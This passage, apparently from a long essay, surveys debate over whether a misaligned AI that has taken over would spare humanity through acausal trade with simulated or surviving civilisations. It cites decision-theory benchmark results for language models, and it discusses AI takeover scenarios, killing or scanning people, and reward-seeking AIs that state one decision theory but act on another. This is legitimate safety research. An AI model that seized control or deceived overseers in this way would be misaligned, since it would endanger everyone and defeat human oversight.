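The AI has to decide whether to spare humanity at a time when it has much to lose by doing so and knows little about its potential trading partners. While it is still fighting, sparing people may create a real risk that it loses everything. Just after it has won, all its factories are on Earth, so working around the inhabitants delays its whole expansion. Once it has factories on other planets, it gives up little more than Earth itself by leaving the planet alone. But a new AI has had little time to work out which distant civilisations might exist in other branches or what they would offer in a trade, whereas a mature one could study the question for centuries. Humanity may already be dead by the time the AI understands the offer well and could accept it with almost no sacrifice.

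Rivals make this worse. If another AI is a week behind, the leading AI could lose the planet by spending a day thinking about other branches, so it would probably act on whatever habits and rough judgements it already had.

An AI that is secure but uncertain has a reason to wait. If keeping Earth livable delays it by a month, as Christiano guessed, and there are no aliens, it loses about one part in 60 billion of its resources. If it sees a 1% chance of later discovering a buyer whose offer is worth one hundred-millionth of a universe, waiting gains it one part in 10 billion in expectation, six times what it loses. But scanning people's brains and storing the results keeps much the same option open, and Greenblatt thought that scanning might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that reasoned like this might well scan everyone and then use the planet.

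Matolcsi's version of the trade also requires the AI to commit itself while it is still too ignorant to tell whether its world is real, whereas Greenblatt's requires it to know enough about other branches to expect something in return from them. A rough estimate of how much the survivors are likely to offer might be enough, since they have all the time they need to predict the AI accurately. But the AI must at least consider the question before it acts.

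A misaligned AI might consider simulations and dismiss them. In his 2022 essay, Soares allowed that some copies of us are in simulations, but thought they probably count for little compared with ordinary physics. He saw no particular reason why the simulators would reward a paperclip AI for being nice to people. Matolcsi replied that a young AI would ask who would simulate Earth at exactly this moment, and would think first of Earth's descendants. He thought human descendants had at least as much reason as AIs to run such a simulation. He argued that working out what they would reward should be a familiar problem, because AIs already learn in training to predict which answers people will approve of. He admitted that this case would be harder because the AI would never have met the simulators.

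Matolcsi also found his critics "weirdly overconfident" that the first AI to take over would be an ideal updateless reasoner rather than a causal one like many people. Habryka disagreed about people, saying that their responses to threats show they don't reason causally. For example, people will often give up a lot to punish someone who has already harmed them, although this can't undo the harm. Neither had evidence about AIs, which may have learned from human writing without acquiring human instincts.

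### A fair trade or a trick

If people can use simulations to persuade an AI to give up a planet, others might use them to persuade it to give up much more. For example, an AI that acts as though the most likely case were true would spare Earth in exchange for ten planets split among a trillion simulations. But anyone else could run ten trillion simulations, offer each copy even less, and ask for the rest of the AI's galaxy, or for the people to be killed after all. People couldn't rely on this AI because it takes so little to persuade it.

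Greenblatt thought it would be "kind of insane" for an AI that cares how many resources it controls to treat simulations this way, since others could then take everything it has. He expected AIs to use a more sensible decision theory, and agreed that humanity shouldn't be able to trick them any better than others can. Matolcsi accepted that an AI with poor judgement might lose badly to other simulators in the long run. He hoped humanity would get its concession first, because humanity's descendants would be the first simulators such an AI thought of. By the time it lost to others, the AI would already have rewritten its code to protect people.

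Soares didn't think anyone could count on that. If the plan requires an AI that is unreasonable in one precise way, somebody has to build that flaw into it and make sure it lasts. He thought this would be about as hard for people as making the AI share their goals. This seems the right answer to any version of the plan that depends on the AI making a mistake, but Matolcsi denied that his did.

In exchange for the planet, he wanted humanity to give up a share of what it owns in the branches where it wins. A paperclip AI that later learned everything about the deal would have no reason to regret it, because it would have given up one planet and ten others would now be full of paperclips. He said he never meant the simulations to get AIs to act against their own interests. He made an exception for his more ambitious offer to an AI that cares mainly about survival, an offer that others could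 also make.

Habryka was still wary of anything that involved fooling a young superintelligence, because he thought it would be very hard and that mature superintelligences would probably retaliate. That is a good reason to prefer Greenblatt's version, which doesn't require the AI to be mistaken about anything. The payment is also such a small share of what the survivors own that they have no need to cheat. The offer then works on an AI that is hard to exploit, provided the AI can tell whether a payment depends on its behaviour.

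### What language models do with copies and predictors

DTBench tests how language models reason about such cases, using 537 multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and guessing gets 40% of these right. The other 130 ask for the model's own attitude, such as whether it would recommend leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly. A model at that level understands the main decision theories, so a future AI is unlikely to be ignorant of the idea of acausal trade.

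Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, compares several Claude models on their understanding of decision theory and their attitudes toward it. Models that understood decision theory better also agreed more often with evidential decision theory. Both understanding and agreement rose when a model spent more effort on its answers.

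Mythos 5 often considered more than the evidential view. In 102 transcripts, it worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. In 90 of these transcripts, Mythos 5 concluded that the functional and evidential theories recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the functional theory agreed with the causal one, and it chose their shared answer 10 times.

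One of the 12 bears on exploitability. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal, which costs $150 million, and the agent will refuse. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because agents who receive the letter and pay never have a scandal. Mythos 5 refused, reasoning that paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. A future AI would also need to distinguish what its choice affects from what its choice is only evidence of, so that it could accept a fair offer from another branch and turn down a trick.

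But Mythos 5 also recognised the problem, named the 2017 paper it came from and wrote down the expected answer. Anthropic notes that the result may partly reflect the model knowing it was being tested. Knowing the expected answer to a published problem does not show that a model would act on it with a planet at stake.

The attitude score is also a rough measure. Commenting on earlier results for Claude Opus 4.7, Cooper explained that some questions also test other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will learn to behave more in line with causal than with evidential decision theory. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as the causal answer, but a model could easily favour the evidential theory and still see no duty to warn anyone. Questions of this type accounted for 16 of its answers that did not fully match the evidential view.

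Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In some prompts, they told the model how similar its decisions were to the other player's, from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

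Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less and less as similarity rose, until it stopped altogether. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and hardly ever the common good, so those that cooperated seem to have done so because they expected to gain.

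That is the motive the trade relies on, and it shows that some current models will act on a non-causal link. The variation between models matters just as much, since only one AI has to win. The experiments also partly support the worry about exploitation. Three models sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were pure noise.

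A model that cooperates with its own copies won't necessarily cooperate with people. A misaligned AI would think very differently from a human civilisation that survived in another branch, so any link between their choices would have to come from the humans' predictions of what the AI would do. The models in these games received a description of the other player and the exact payoffs. None had to infer that a distant party existed or value a reward it would never see.

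Training could also push models towards causal reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. "RL" is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more common if it earns a high score. Kimi played against copies of itself. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got nothing. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. Suppose a share *c* of the copies cooperate. On average, cooperating then earns

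*c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1,

while defecting earns 2*c*. Defecting is always one point better, so training that rewards each answer for beating the group average makes defection more common, although the copies end up with nothing instead of a point each.

The experiment used 32 versions of the game and ran for 70 training steps. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct when asked directly. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers switched from the evidential to the causal side and only 2 switched the other way. When asked 20 times before training whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi never agreed. After training, it agreed 18 times. But it still said no every time when asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, so the change depended a good deal on the wording.

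The researchers chose this set-up to make the effect easy to produce, and thought companies were very unlikely to train on anything so direct. They expected the pressure in ordinary training with several AIs to be much weaker and noisier, though there might be far more of it, and thought developers might easily reverse it. Without any such training, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct in all 100 attempts.

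Those answers may not predict behaviour either. Alex Mallen argued on Redwood Research's blog in 2026 that AIs which seek reward will probably behave causally, because training reinforces defection in the way Kimi's did. He added that such an AI might still endorse evidential decision theory in a philosophical discussion if it expected a reward for it. It could therefore score very well on DTBench and explain why it would trade with other branches, but ignore them once it had taken over.

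## The objection that reasoning this speculative should not guide decisions

A skeptic can refuse to act on the argument for trade without having refuted any single step of it. The argument depends on assumptions about branches we can't observe, the motives of civilisations we have never met and the reasoning of an AI that hasn't been built. On this view, a conclusion that needs so many contested steps should have little influence on decisions, however well each step holds up in debate.

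The objection applies both to people deciding how much comfort to take from the argument and to an AI that has taken over and is deciding whether to give up a planet because of it. If the AI also refuses to act on reasoning this speculative, it will ignore the offered trade even if the argument is sound.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Yair Halberstadt quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that if a clever proof required him to let angry seagulls peck out his eyes, he would just not do it and switch to other axioms. Greenblatt replied that sparing people is in the AI's interest because doing so gets it more of what it wants. Halberstadt said this was true "if you accept a whole bunch of assumptions", but that the AI could also just not do it. Matolcsi was very sympathetic to this view and thought it quite plausible that an AI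 would not think very carefully about such things, would dismiss simulations and trade as unreal because it couldn't see them, and would kill everyone.

### What the trade takes for granted

There are at least nine assumptions. The table puts those that people can best check at the top.

| Premise | Could anyone test it before a takeover? |
|---|---|
| Sparing people takes a tiny share of an AI's resources | Largely, from astronomy and engineering |
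| The AI's way of deciding gives weight to an offer it can't see | Partly, on existing models |
| The AI wants things in places it will never see, and always wants more of them | Partly, on existing models |
| Survivors can predict the AI, or simulate its world convincingly | Partly, on a small scale |
| Some survivors would choose to pay | Partly, by asking people now alive |
| The AI considers the offer while there are still people to spare | Hardly |
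| Survivors exist | Only by becoming one |
| They have enough measure to make a worthwhile offer | No |
| Nobody pays the AI more to do something that harms people | No |

If the nine premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 39% chance that they were all true. At 80% each, the chance would be 13%, and at 50%, about 0.2%. But anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely this way by dividing the argument for it into more steps. The premises are also not independent, since a civilisation that managed to control its own AI would probably be good at predicting other AIs too. And a trade could happen in more than one way. An AI that reasons causally would ignore a mere prediction, but real simulations might persuade it.

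Further steps in the reasoning can also reverse the conclusion. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it existed. He noticed that an AI that found its life constantly miserable might therefore infer that no decent civilisation would have simulated it, decide that its world was real and kill everyone. He also suggested that survivors could tamper with the thinking of simulated AIs to make them underestimate humanity's chances, so that a real AI that calculated very low chances could not trust the result. But an AI with that much reason to doubt its calculations should also doubt the calculation that favours sparing people.

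The premise about how the AI decides depends on a dispute that philosophers have not settled. The essay *Functional Decision Theory* attacks the theory of that name and says that no academic decision theorists accept it. Its main objection is that there is no fact about what a merely similar process would do if the agent's own decision procedure gave a different output. This objection applies to the trade because a predictor in another branch would not be a copy of the AI. But the trade does not require functional decision theory. Evidential decision theory, one of the two theories that academic philosophers take seriously, also favours sparing people if doing so is good evidence that survivors have kept their side of the trade.

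*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that any decision theory is the right one, because "better" can mean several things. In Newcomb's problem, a player whose programming was miraculously overridden at the moment of choice would gain by taking both boxes, but the actual players who end up richer are those who take one. A commenter on the piece suspected that people who argue from evidential decision theory to cooperation across the multiverse are assuming some independent fact about what is rational. If there is no such fact, greater intelligence won't necessarily lead an AI to the theory that the trade requires, and people could find out which theory an AI follows only by studying that AI.

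### An AI as confused as we are

A commenter called Ape in the coat thought that all proposals like Matolcsi's make the same mistake, in which people confused about anthropic reasoning decide that some course of action is reasonable, then assume that an AI will be confused in exactly the same way and decide the same thing. The commenter guessed that simulation arguments wouldn't bother an AI at all unless somebody deliberately made it vulnerable to them.

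The competing rules of measure give this objection some support, since people have argued over them for decades and an AI might settle on a rule that nobody has considered. Greenblatt again replied that the AI stands to gain. Ape in the coat still thought the deal unfair, because one side knows far more than the other. If someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it and offers you odds of 99 to 1 on heads, you should wonder why they are offering such generous odds when they already know the result.

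It makes sense to refuse a bet on a coin toss if the other person can decide whether to offer it after seeing the coin. If they had to announce the odds before the toss and honour them either way, betting on heads would be an excellent deal. Survivors who commit in advance to rewarding every simulated AI that complies are like the person who announces the odds before the toss. They know which AIs are simulated but don't use that knowledge to choose which ones to reward, so on average the AI loses nothing from their having it.

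The warning about projection is harder to answer, but it applies to both sides. The prediction that an AI would dismiss simulation arguments is also a guess about a kind of mind nobody has observed. Today's language models learn from human writing, including writing about these puzzles, so they may well have picked up human confusions. It is unclear whether an AI would keep those confusions after becoming much more intelligent.

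### The Higgs boson and its missing companions

Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, had similar doubts and compared the debate to particle physics before 2012. Physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson, a particle linked to how other particles get their mass. Many also expected to find a new symmetry and a set of accompanying particles, which would explain why the Higgs isn't enormously heavier. They wrote thousands of papers, perhaps tens of thousands, proposing particular versions of this idea. So far physicists have found only the Higgs, and most of those working on the problem now look for a different explanation.

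Porter thought that ideas such as acausal trade are somewhat useful as reminders of how unfamiliar a superintelligence's view of the world might be. But in Porter's view, people had elaborated these ideas in great detail on poor foundations while neglecting more straightforward topics, and anything new that does appear may look quite different from them. Another commenter applied the comparison to LessWrong as a whole. They thought the site was right that AI would change the world in extreme and weird ways, but wrong in most of its specific stories.

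If anything, the comparison makes acausal trade look better supported than it is. The physicists were extending a theory that had passed many precise tests, and they could build a collider to check their predictions. Nobody can build an experiment to detect trades in other branches. However, the physicists' failure doesn't show in which direction a speculative argument is likely to be wrong. The Higgs mass still needs an explanation, and a superintelligence may have reasons for sparing people, or for killing them, that nobody on the forum has imagined.

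### Pascal's wallet

Philosophers have studied an extreme case of acting on a doubtful argument. Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger tells Pascal that if he hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic powers to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which makes the expected return 100 days. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

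An AI that gives up a planet for the sake of people it will never meet looks rather like the victim in Pascal's mugging, who gives in to an improbable claim because the stakes are so high. The commenter Lao Mein thought that an AI open to such arguments would lose everything to other muggers and so never take over the world. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a mugger who threatens to destroy paperclips throughout an infinite universe. A paperclip AI might give in even if it thought the threat had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, and it might change its own goals to protect itself from such demands. That change might also make it ignore honest offers that seemed improbable.

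Refusing all threats would not be enough to protect an AI from Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* contrasts Bostrom's story, in which the mugger offers a reward, with a version popular on LessWrong, in which the mugger threatens to simulate and torture people. A policy of ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides deals with the threat but not the offer. The survivors also offer a reward, so an AI has to judge whether to believe them.

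In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. An AI could do the same when it assesses the trade. On Greenblatt's figures, and assuming there are no aliens, the offer is worth 50 times what the AI would lose by a year's delay. It should therefore accept unless it is more than 98% sure that the reasoning is mistaken and nobody will pay. The AI would need at least a one in 50 chance of being paid, which is far higher than the one in 10 quadrillion at which Pascal hands over his wallet.

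The optimists can therefore fairly deny that the trade is a Pascal's mugging, as long as survivors are reasonably common and the delay is short. At Matolcsi's ceiling for the delay, though, the slightest doubt would be enough for the AI to refuse. If survivors are very rare, the trade can amount to a mugging. An AI that considers only its own reward, and sees one chance in a billion of receiving ten trillion planets, would be giving up a planet for almost certainly nothing. But if luck decides the outcome separately in each branch, survivors exist in one-billionth of reality. An AI that cares about all of reality would then not be gambling, because it would be certain to receive the planets in that small part.

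### Tiny chances of vast rewards

Philosophers disagree about whether Pascal is making a mistake. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly use it to save a life with bednets, or to one whose research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. A fanatic gives to the research even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

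Many people find fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than a certain modest benefit, absurd. Some philosophers would ignore any outcome whose probability is low enough, and many economists put an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. His *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this last argument against more recent objections.

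A paperclip AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips is a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense, because it would give up a certain, modest payoff for a tiny chance of a large enough one. It would therefore be especially willing to trade with survivors who are unlikely to exist but would control vast resources if they did. An AI with an upper limit on how much it can value any outcome may refuse such an offer no matter how many planets the survivors add.

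Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, takes an intermediate position. He proposes that an agent should choose one option over another if, for every level of value, the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and a better chance for some. If the agent is already very uncertain how good the world will turn out to be, this rule favours many of the gambles with higher expected value. But it doesn't require gambles that look good only because of a sufficiently small chance of an extreme prize. An AI that followed this rule might have to accept the trade if survivors were common, but be free to refuse it if they were rare enough.

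However, skeptics can't simply adopt a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, notes that most real choices involve small changes to a substantial probability. A voter's candidate, for example, usually has a fair chance of winning already, and one more vote raises it slightly. Tarsney proves that a general rule against giving up a substantial sure gain for an arbitrarily small change of this kind conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should instead allow agents to have no settled preference in such cases. That would be a problem for the trade, because if an AI could rationally either accept an unlikely offer or ignore it, survivors couldn't predict its choice just from knowing that it was rational.

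### Not knowing which way the unknowns point

An AI might also be unable to tell whether sparing people would benefit it overall. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when an agent does not know whether the remote effects of an act are good or bad on balance, and those effects could outweigh everything nearer. "Unawareness" is worse, because the possibilities that matter most may be ones the agent has never thought of. Matolcsi wrote that his hope could fail in a similar way, if there were so many possible simulators, with so many different goals, that the AI would do what it had wanted to do anyway, or would obey simulators hostile to people. He thought it quite unlikely that many other possible simulators would be as plausible as a successful humanity.

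Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, use such unconsidered possibilities to argue that Pascal can refuse the mugger. In their dialogue, a stranger points to the mugger's companions and asks what would happen if one of them gave Pascal the same enormous reward for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's promise, so the two possibilities cancel out. The mugger succeeds only by drawing attention to one of them. Hiller and Hasan still think Pascal should act on some small risks. He should step back in case the mugger hits him, because stepping back lowers that risk and no matching risk offsets the benefit.

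Skeptics of acausal trade can say something similar. For every unknown party that would reward an AI for sparing people, there may be another that would reward it for killing them. But perfect symmetry would actually help the optimists. Let *h* be the value of humanity's offer, *c* what the AI loses by sparing people, and *u* the net value of whatever unknown parties would pay it for sparing them. The AI gains by sparing people when

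*h* + *u* > *c*.

If the unknown rewards cancel exactly, *u* is zero and the comparison between *h* and *c* is unchanged. The skeptic's objection therefore works only if the AI cannot put a number on *u*. Suppose it knows only that *u* lies somewhere between minus a millionth and plus a millionth of a universe. Greenblatt's offer of one part in 100 million is then a hundred times too small to settle the question, and the loss from a year's delay, at one part in 5 billion, is 5,000 times too small. An AI this uncertain has no clear reason either to spare people or to kill them. It might well fall back on habits from its training or continue what it was already doing.

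It also matters whether humanity's offer has a true opposite. Hiller and Hasan add that a being with unlimited powers probably wouldn't bother with Pascal's wallet, so the request is itself evidence against the mugger's story. One could similarly ask why a civilisation with 10²¹ stars would bother with one planet. The optimists can answer that some of its members would regard the planet as home. It is harder to think of anyone with an equally strong motive to offer resources in exchange for these particular people's deaths. That gives humanity's offer some advantage, although unawareness means that the parties who matter may be hard to think of.

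### Being kind to crows

People can test how seriously they take such reasoning by applying it to themselves. Matolcsi believed that whatever should convince an AI that it is probably in a simulation should convince people too. Yet he tentatively concluded that this shouldn't change what people do, which he found "a little suspicious". He said the AI's situation differs because it would have a clear best guess about what its simulators wanted, while people have little to guide them beyond ordinary morality.

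TsviBT replied that people should at least avoid severely offending the "Corvid-god", meaning a powerful AI built by the descendants of crows in some other history. The same would apply to elephants, whales and Neanderthals. If an AI should heed humans who might be simulating it, humans should heed crows' descendants who might be simulating them.

Shlegeris answered that people could wait to consider what the crows' descendants want until they consider running Matolcsi's simulations. Matolcsi wasn't proposing that anyone should do much differently now. TsviBT thought the right time was as soon as one could make such an agreement, so anyone who believes that people can already make one should stop being mean to crows at once. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi does expect the AI to act early, before it can run powerful simulations of its own. Shlegeris conceded that the two cases were more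 alike than he had made them sound, but thought an AI in that position would plausibly have far more thinking on the subject to draw on than people do now.

Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well, and that simulations add a little to the case for it. But he didn't expect many future humans to simulate a world where crows industrialise and primates never advance beyond baboons, and then reward the crows for treating the baboons well, so he didn't expect the descendants of crows to do the equivalent for crows. People don't care much more about baboons than about hippos, although baboons are far closer relatives. Humanity's descendants, by contrast, might include people who had lived through the danger themselves.

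*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) accepts the broader conclusion that TsviBT used as a challenge, arguing that the strong would also have a reason to protect unfortunate people, weaker countries and weaker animals. A skeptical reply is that human behaviour is poor evidence of what is common in the universe, especially if humans adopt it to fool a superintelligence. A powerful civilisation that had already solved its alignment problem would have no reason to invent such tests.

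Matolcsi's answer shows that the case for kindness to crows is weaker than the case for sparing people. But it relies on a guess about what a far more advanced civilisation would care about, and skeptics distrust such guesses. The exchange is also weak evidence of how intelligent beings respond to these arguments. Everyone in it understood why they might owe something to crows, but nobody reported treating crows differently as a result. An AI might likewise understand the case for sparing people and not act on it.

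### Uncertainty about being killed

The optimists' best reply is that deep uncertainty also counts against confident predictions of doom. We can't be very sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone if we don't know what it would make of simulations, distant buyers and unsettled decision theory. Matolcsi ended his post by calling his argument a pretty strong case against giving more than an 80% probability to AI killing literally everyone, and he asked people who say such things either to stop or to explain where he had gone wrong. Greenblatt agreed, and hoped such people would be more careful in future. To make this point, the optimists only need to show a more than negligible chance that an AI would spare people, whether because of the trade or for any other reason. They don't have to show that any of the nine premises is certain, or even that all nine are probably true together.

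Uncertainty about what an AI would do doesn't make survival as likely as extinction. Someone who knows nothing about how a lottery works still shouldn't expect to win it. Most of the things an AI could do with a planet's matter would leave no room for people, so they survive only if the AI has some reason to keep them. Optimists think ignorance helps their case because, as Christiano argued, a slight reason may be enough. But he also recognised that slight reasons can count against keeping people.

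Unknown parties might also want people alive for purposes those people would hate. Greenblatt and Soares, for example, imagined aliens who might pay for rituals or buy stored human minds. Either purchase would make "the AI will kill everyone" false, or at least debatable. Uncertainty about other possible buyers is therefore a reason to be less confident of extinction, but a much weaker reason to expect people to go on living freely on Earth.

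## Whether counting on the trade breeds complacency about alignment

People who expect a distant civilisation to trade with a misaligned AI for their survival might put less effort into alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intended. A researcher might spend years on bargaining schemes instead, or voters who feel a little safer might stop pressing governments to act.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Habryka defended Soares's 2022 essay partly because the hopes Soares attacked were "trying to change what people do right now". Greenblatt doubted that many people who cared about AI safety were working on such schemes. He thought the essay's main message was that readers shouldn't feel good about their situation.

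### A multiplier on success

Habryka argued that trade gives nobody a reason to work less on alignment. He called it a "potential multiplier on our success", which makes success more valuable but doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. Survivors have something to trade only if they have kept control of an AI somewhere. Anyone who cares about the long-run future should still try to secure as much control over it as possible, and can use that control to bargain later.

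On this view, decision theory can't make an AI care about people or enlarge humanity's total share of reality. If survivors give up a galaxy to save a doomed Earth, humanity owns fewer planets than before, but in more branches. Matolcsi agreed that gaining control of the future was a good way to have more to bargain with, and that working out the details of the trade was probably not a top priority.

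However, knowing that success is better than failure doesn't tell anyone how hard to work for it. That depends on how much better it is, which trade can change. Let *p* be the share of branches in which people keep control, *c* the share of a universe that each of those branches pays, and *v* the value of a spared Earth, measured in universes. If the survivors can afford to save every lost Earth, the total value is

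*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*v*.

With trade, turning one failure into a success adds 1 − *c* − *v* instead of 1. For someone who puts *v* at a hundred-thousandth and gives up a millionth, trade lowers this gain by 11 parts in a million. For someone who puts *v* at one half, trade lowers it by half.

If there are too few surviving branches to save every lost Earth, trade has the opposite effect. Suppose each surviving branch can save only *k* lost Earths. Each additional success then adds 1 − *c* + *kv*, which is more than 1 as long as the rescues are worth more than what the survivors give up for them. Habryka's word "multiplier" then fits exactly, and believing in the trade is a reason to work harder on alignment.

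### Relying on the fund shrinks it

The resources for a rescue come from civilisations that succeeded, so a general slackening of effort would leave less to rescue anyone with. It would also leave more people in need of rescue. If a share *p* of civilisations succeeds and each gives 1/*Y* of its universe, the amount available for each lost universe is

*p* / ((1 − *p*)*Y*).

If *Y* is a million, as Greenblatt suggested, a 50% success rate provides one millionth of a universe for each universe lost. If civilisations relax and the rate falls to 40%, that amount falls by a third. At 10%, it is one part in 9 million, and at 1%, one part in 99 million, which only just covers a year's delay at Matolcsi's ceiling. At 0.5%, survivors could compensate only about half of the AIs for such a delay.

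The insurance pool relies on civilisations in similar positions making similar choices. If our willingness to contribute is evidence that others will contribute, then our decision to relax about alignment is evidence that they will relax too. On a purely causal view, this link doesn't matter and the ordinary free-rider problem applies: a single civilisation can leave the work to others because its own success adds almost nothing to a pool drawn from all of reality.

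The survivors might also object to funding a civilisation that hadn't tried to align its AI. As Soares restated the proposal, they would compensate the AIs that destroyed other civilisations only after checking that those civilisations would have offered the same compensation if they had won. A superintelligence capable of that check could presumably also tell whether people had neglected alignment because they expected a rescue. Insurers don't knowingly pay people who burn down their own houses, and even the lifelong smoker in Soares's analogy didn't take up smoking because he was insured.

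### Who has less to lose

Suppose the risk of takeover is 50%, and news of the trade raises the chance that humanity is spared afterwards from zero to 50%. Each person's chance of being killed then falls from 50% to 25%. For someone who counts only deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would save 40 million lives on average instead of 80 million, so this person has half as much to gain from preventing takeover.

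Someone who cares about humanity's control of its future would still gain almost as much from preventing an AI takeover, even if a trade might spare Earth. If the trade worked, humanity would keep one planet and the AI would keep the rest of a universe with at least 10²¹ stars. Even if this person thinks Earth is worth 1% of everything humanity could have had, a 50% chance of keeping it lowers the gain from preventing takeover by only half a percent. For a person who gives equal weight to present lives and to control of the future, the same chance would lower the gain by about a quarter.

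Halving the gain wouldn't necessarily halve anyone's effort. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so 40 million lives is more than 60 years of malaria deaths. A donor who thought a given sum could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still find that hard to beat. The smaller gain would matter more to someone who was already close to choosing another cause. It could also matter to people who want AI developed quickly because they hope it will cure diseases, since takeover would now seem half as deadly to them while the harm from waiting would be the same.

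Greenblatt accepted part of this. He thought the argument for trade and others like it should make people with ordinary moral views care less about AI takeover, since there is a reasonable chance that the mechanisms they describe would save many people in the most straightforward sense. But he also wrote for Redwood Research in 2025 that moderate disagreements about the death toll, such as expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people instead of 90%, probably shouldn't change people's actions much. For someone who counts only present deaths, that difference is large, because it reduces the gain from preventing takeover by 72%. Greenblatt was writing about "typical worldviews", though, and he noted that a takeover without extinction would still leave humans without power and probably make the future much less good.

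Matolcsi had warned his readers against complacency, and he wanted people to prevent takeover "in the normal way" so that they could fill the universe with good things. He wasn't fully convinced that anyone should ever build a superintelligence, and he wished humanity would pause for a very long time, until a wiser and better coordinated generation could decide whether to try again. Greenblatt suggested that more competent aliens might rescue people even if humans always failed at alignment, but added that this was "even less good to depend on".

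### Has anyone relaxed?

There is no direct evidence that arguments about acausal trade have led anyone to work less on alignment. An experiment could test this fairly easily, for example by showing the argument to only some readers and then asking all of them how much they would give up to slow AI development. The argument might even increase effort, since people who think death is certain may see no point in trying.

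The closest evidence is a shift in priorities among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observed that they seem more concerned with other dangers from AI than they used to be. She suggested that they might be responding to better prospects for alignment, the speed of AI progress and worries about how the United States is governed. She also thought sociological reasons were plausible, so she wasn't sure how far to follow the trend. She did not include acausal trade among her explanations.

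In the replies, the philosopher William MacAskill argued, much as Christiano had, that humans would survive most takeovers because even a slight motive to keep some of them alive would be enough. He listed trade with human-like creatures elsewhere among the possible motives, along with nostalgia and a wish to experiment on people. But he didn't conclude that AI safety matters less, because he thought its purpose was to settle who guides the future, and an AI that disempowered humanity would still spread to the stars.

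MacAskill also reported a survey from a meeting on existential security that February, in which 16 people ranked nine areas where a talented person might work. Misaligned AI came second, behind the use of AI to concentrate power among a few people, and acausal trade came eighth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative, but the survey is weak evidence that people who know these arguments still want others to work on alignment. If believing that humanity will survive does change what they do, they may switch to other dangers from AI rather than do less overall.

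### What to tell the public

Someone who warns the public that AI will kill everyone has a practical reason to leave out an argument that it might not. Greenblatt thought writers who rebut a bad argument should explain the limits of the rebuttal, particularly when a stronger argument sounds similar. He also thought they shouldn't imply they have given strong evidence against a conclusion when they have rebutted only bad arguments for it and better ones are fairly well known. He thought Soares's 2022 essay broke both rules, and he had similar complaints about other posts by Soares and Yudkowsky, including the one about sunlight.

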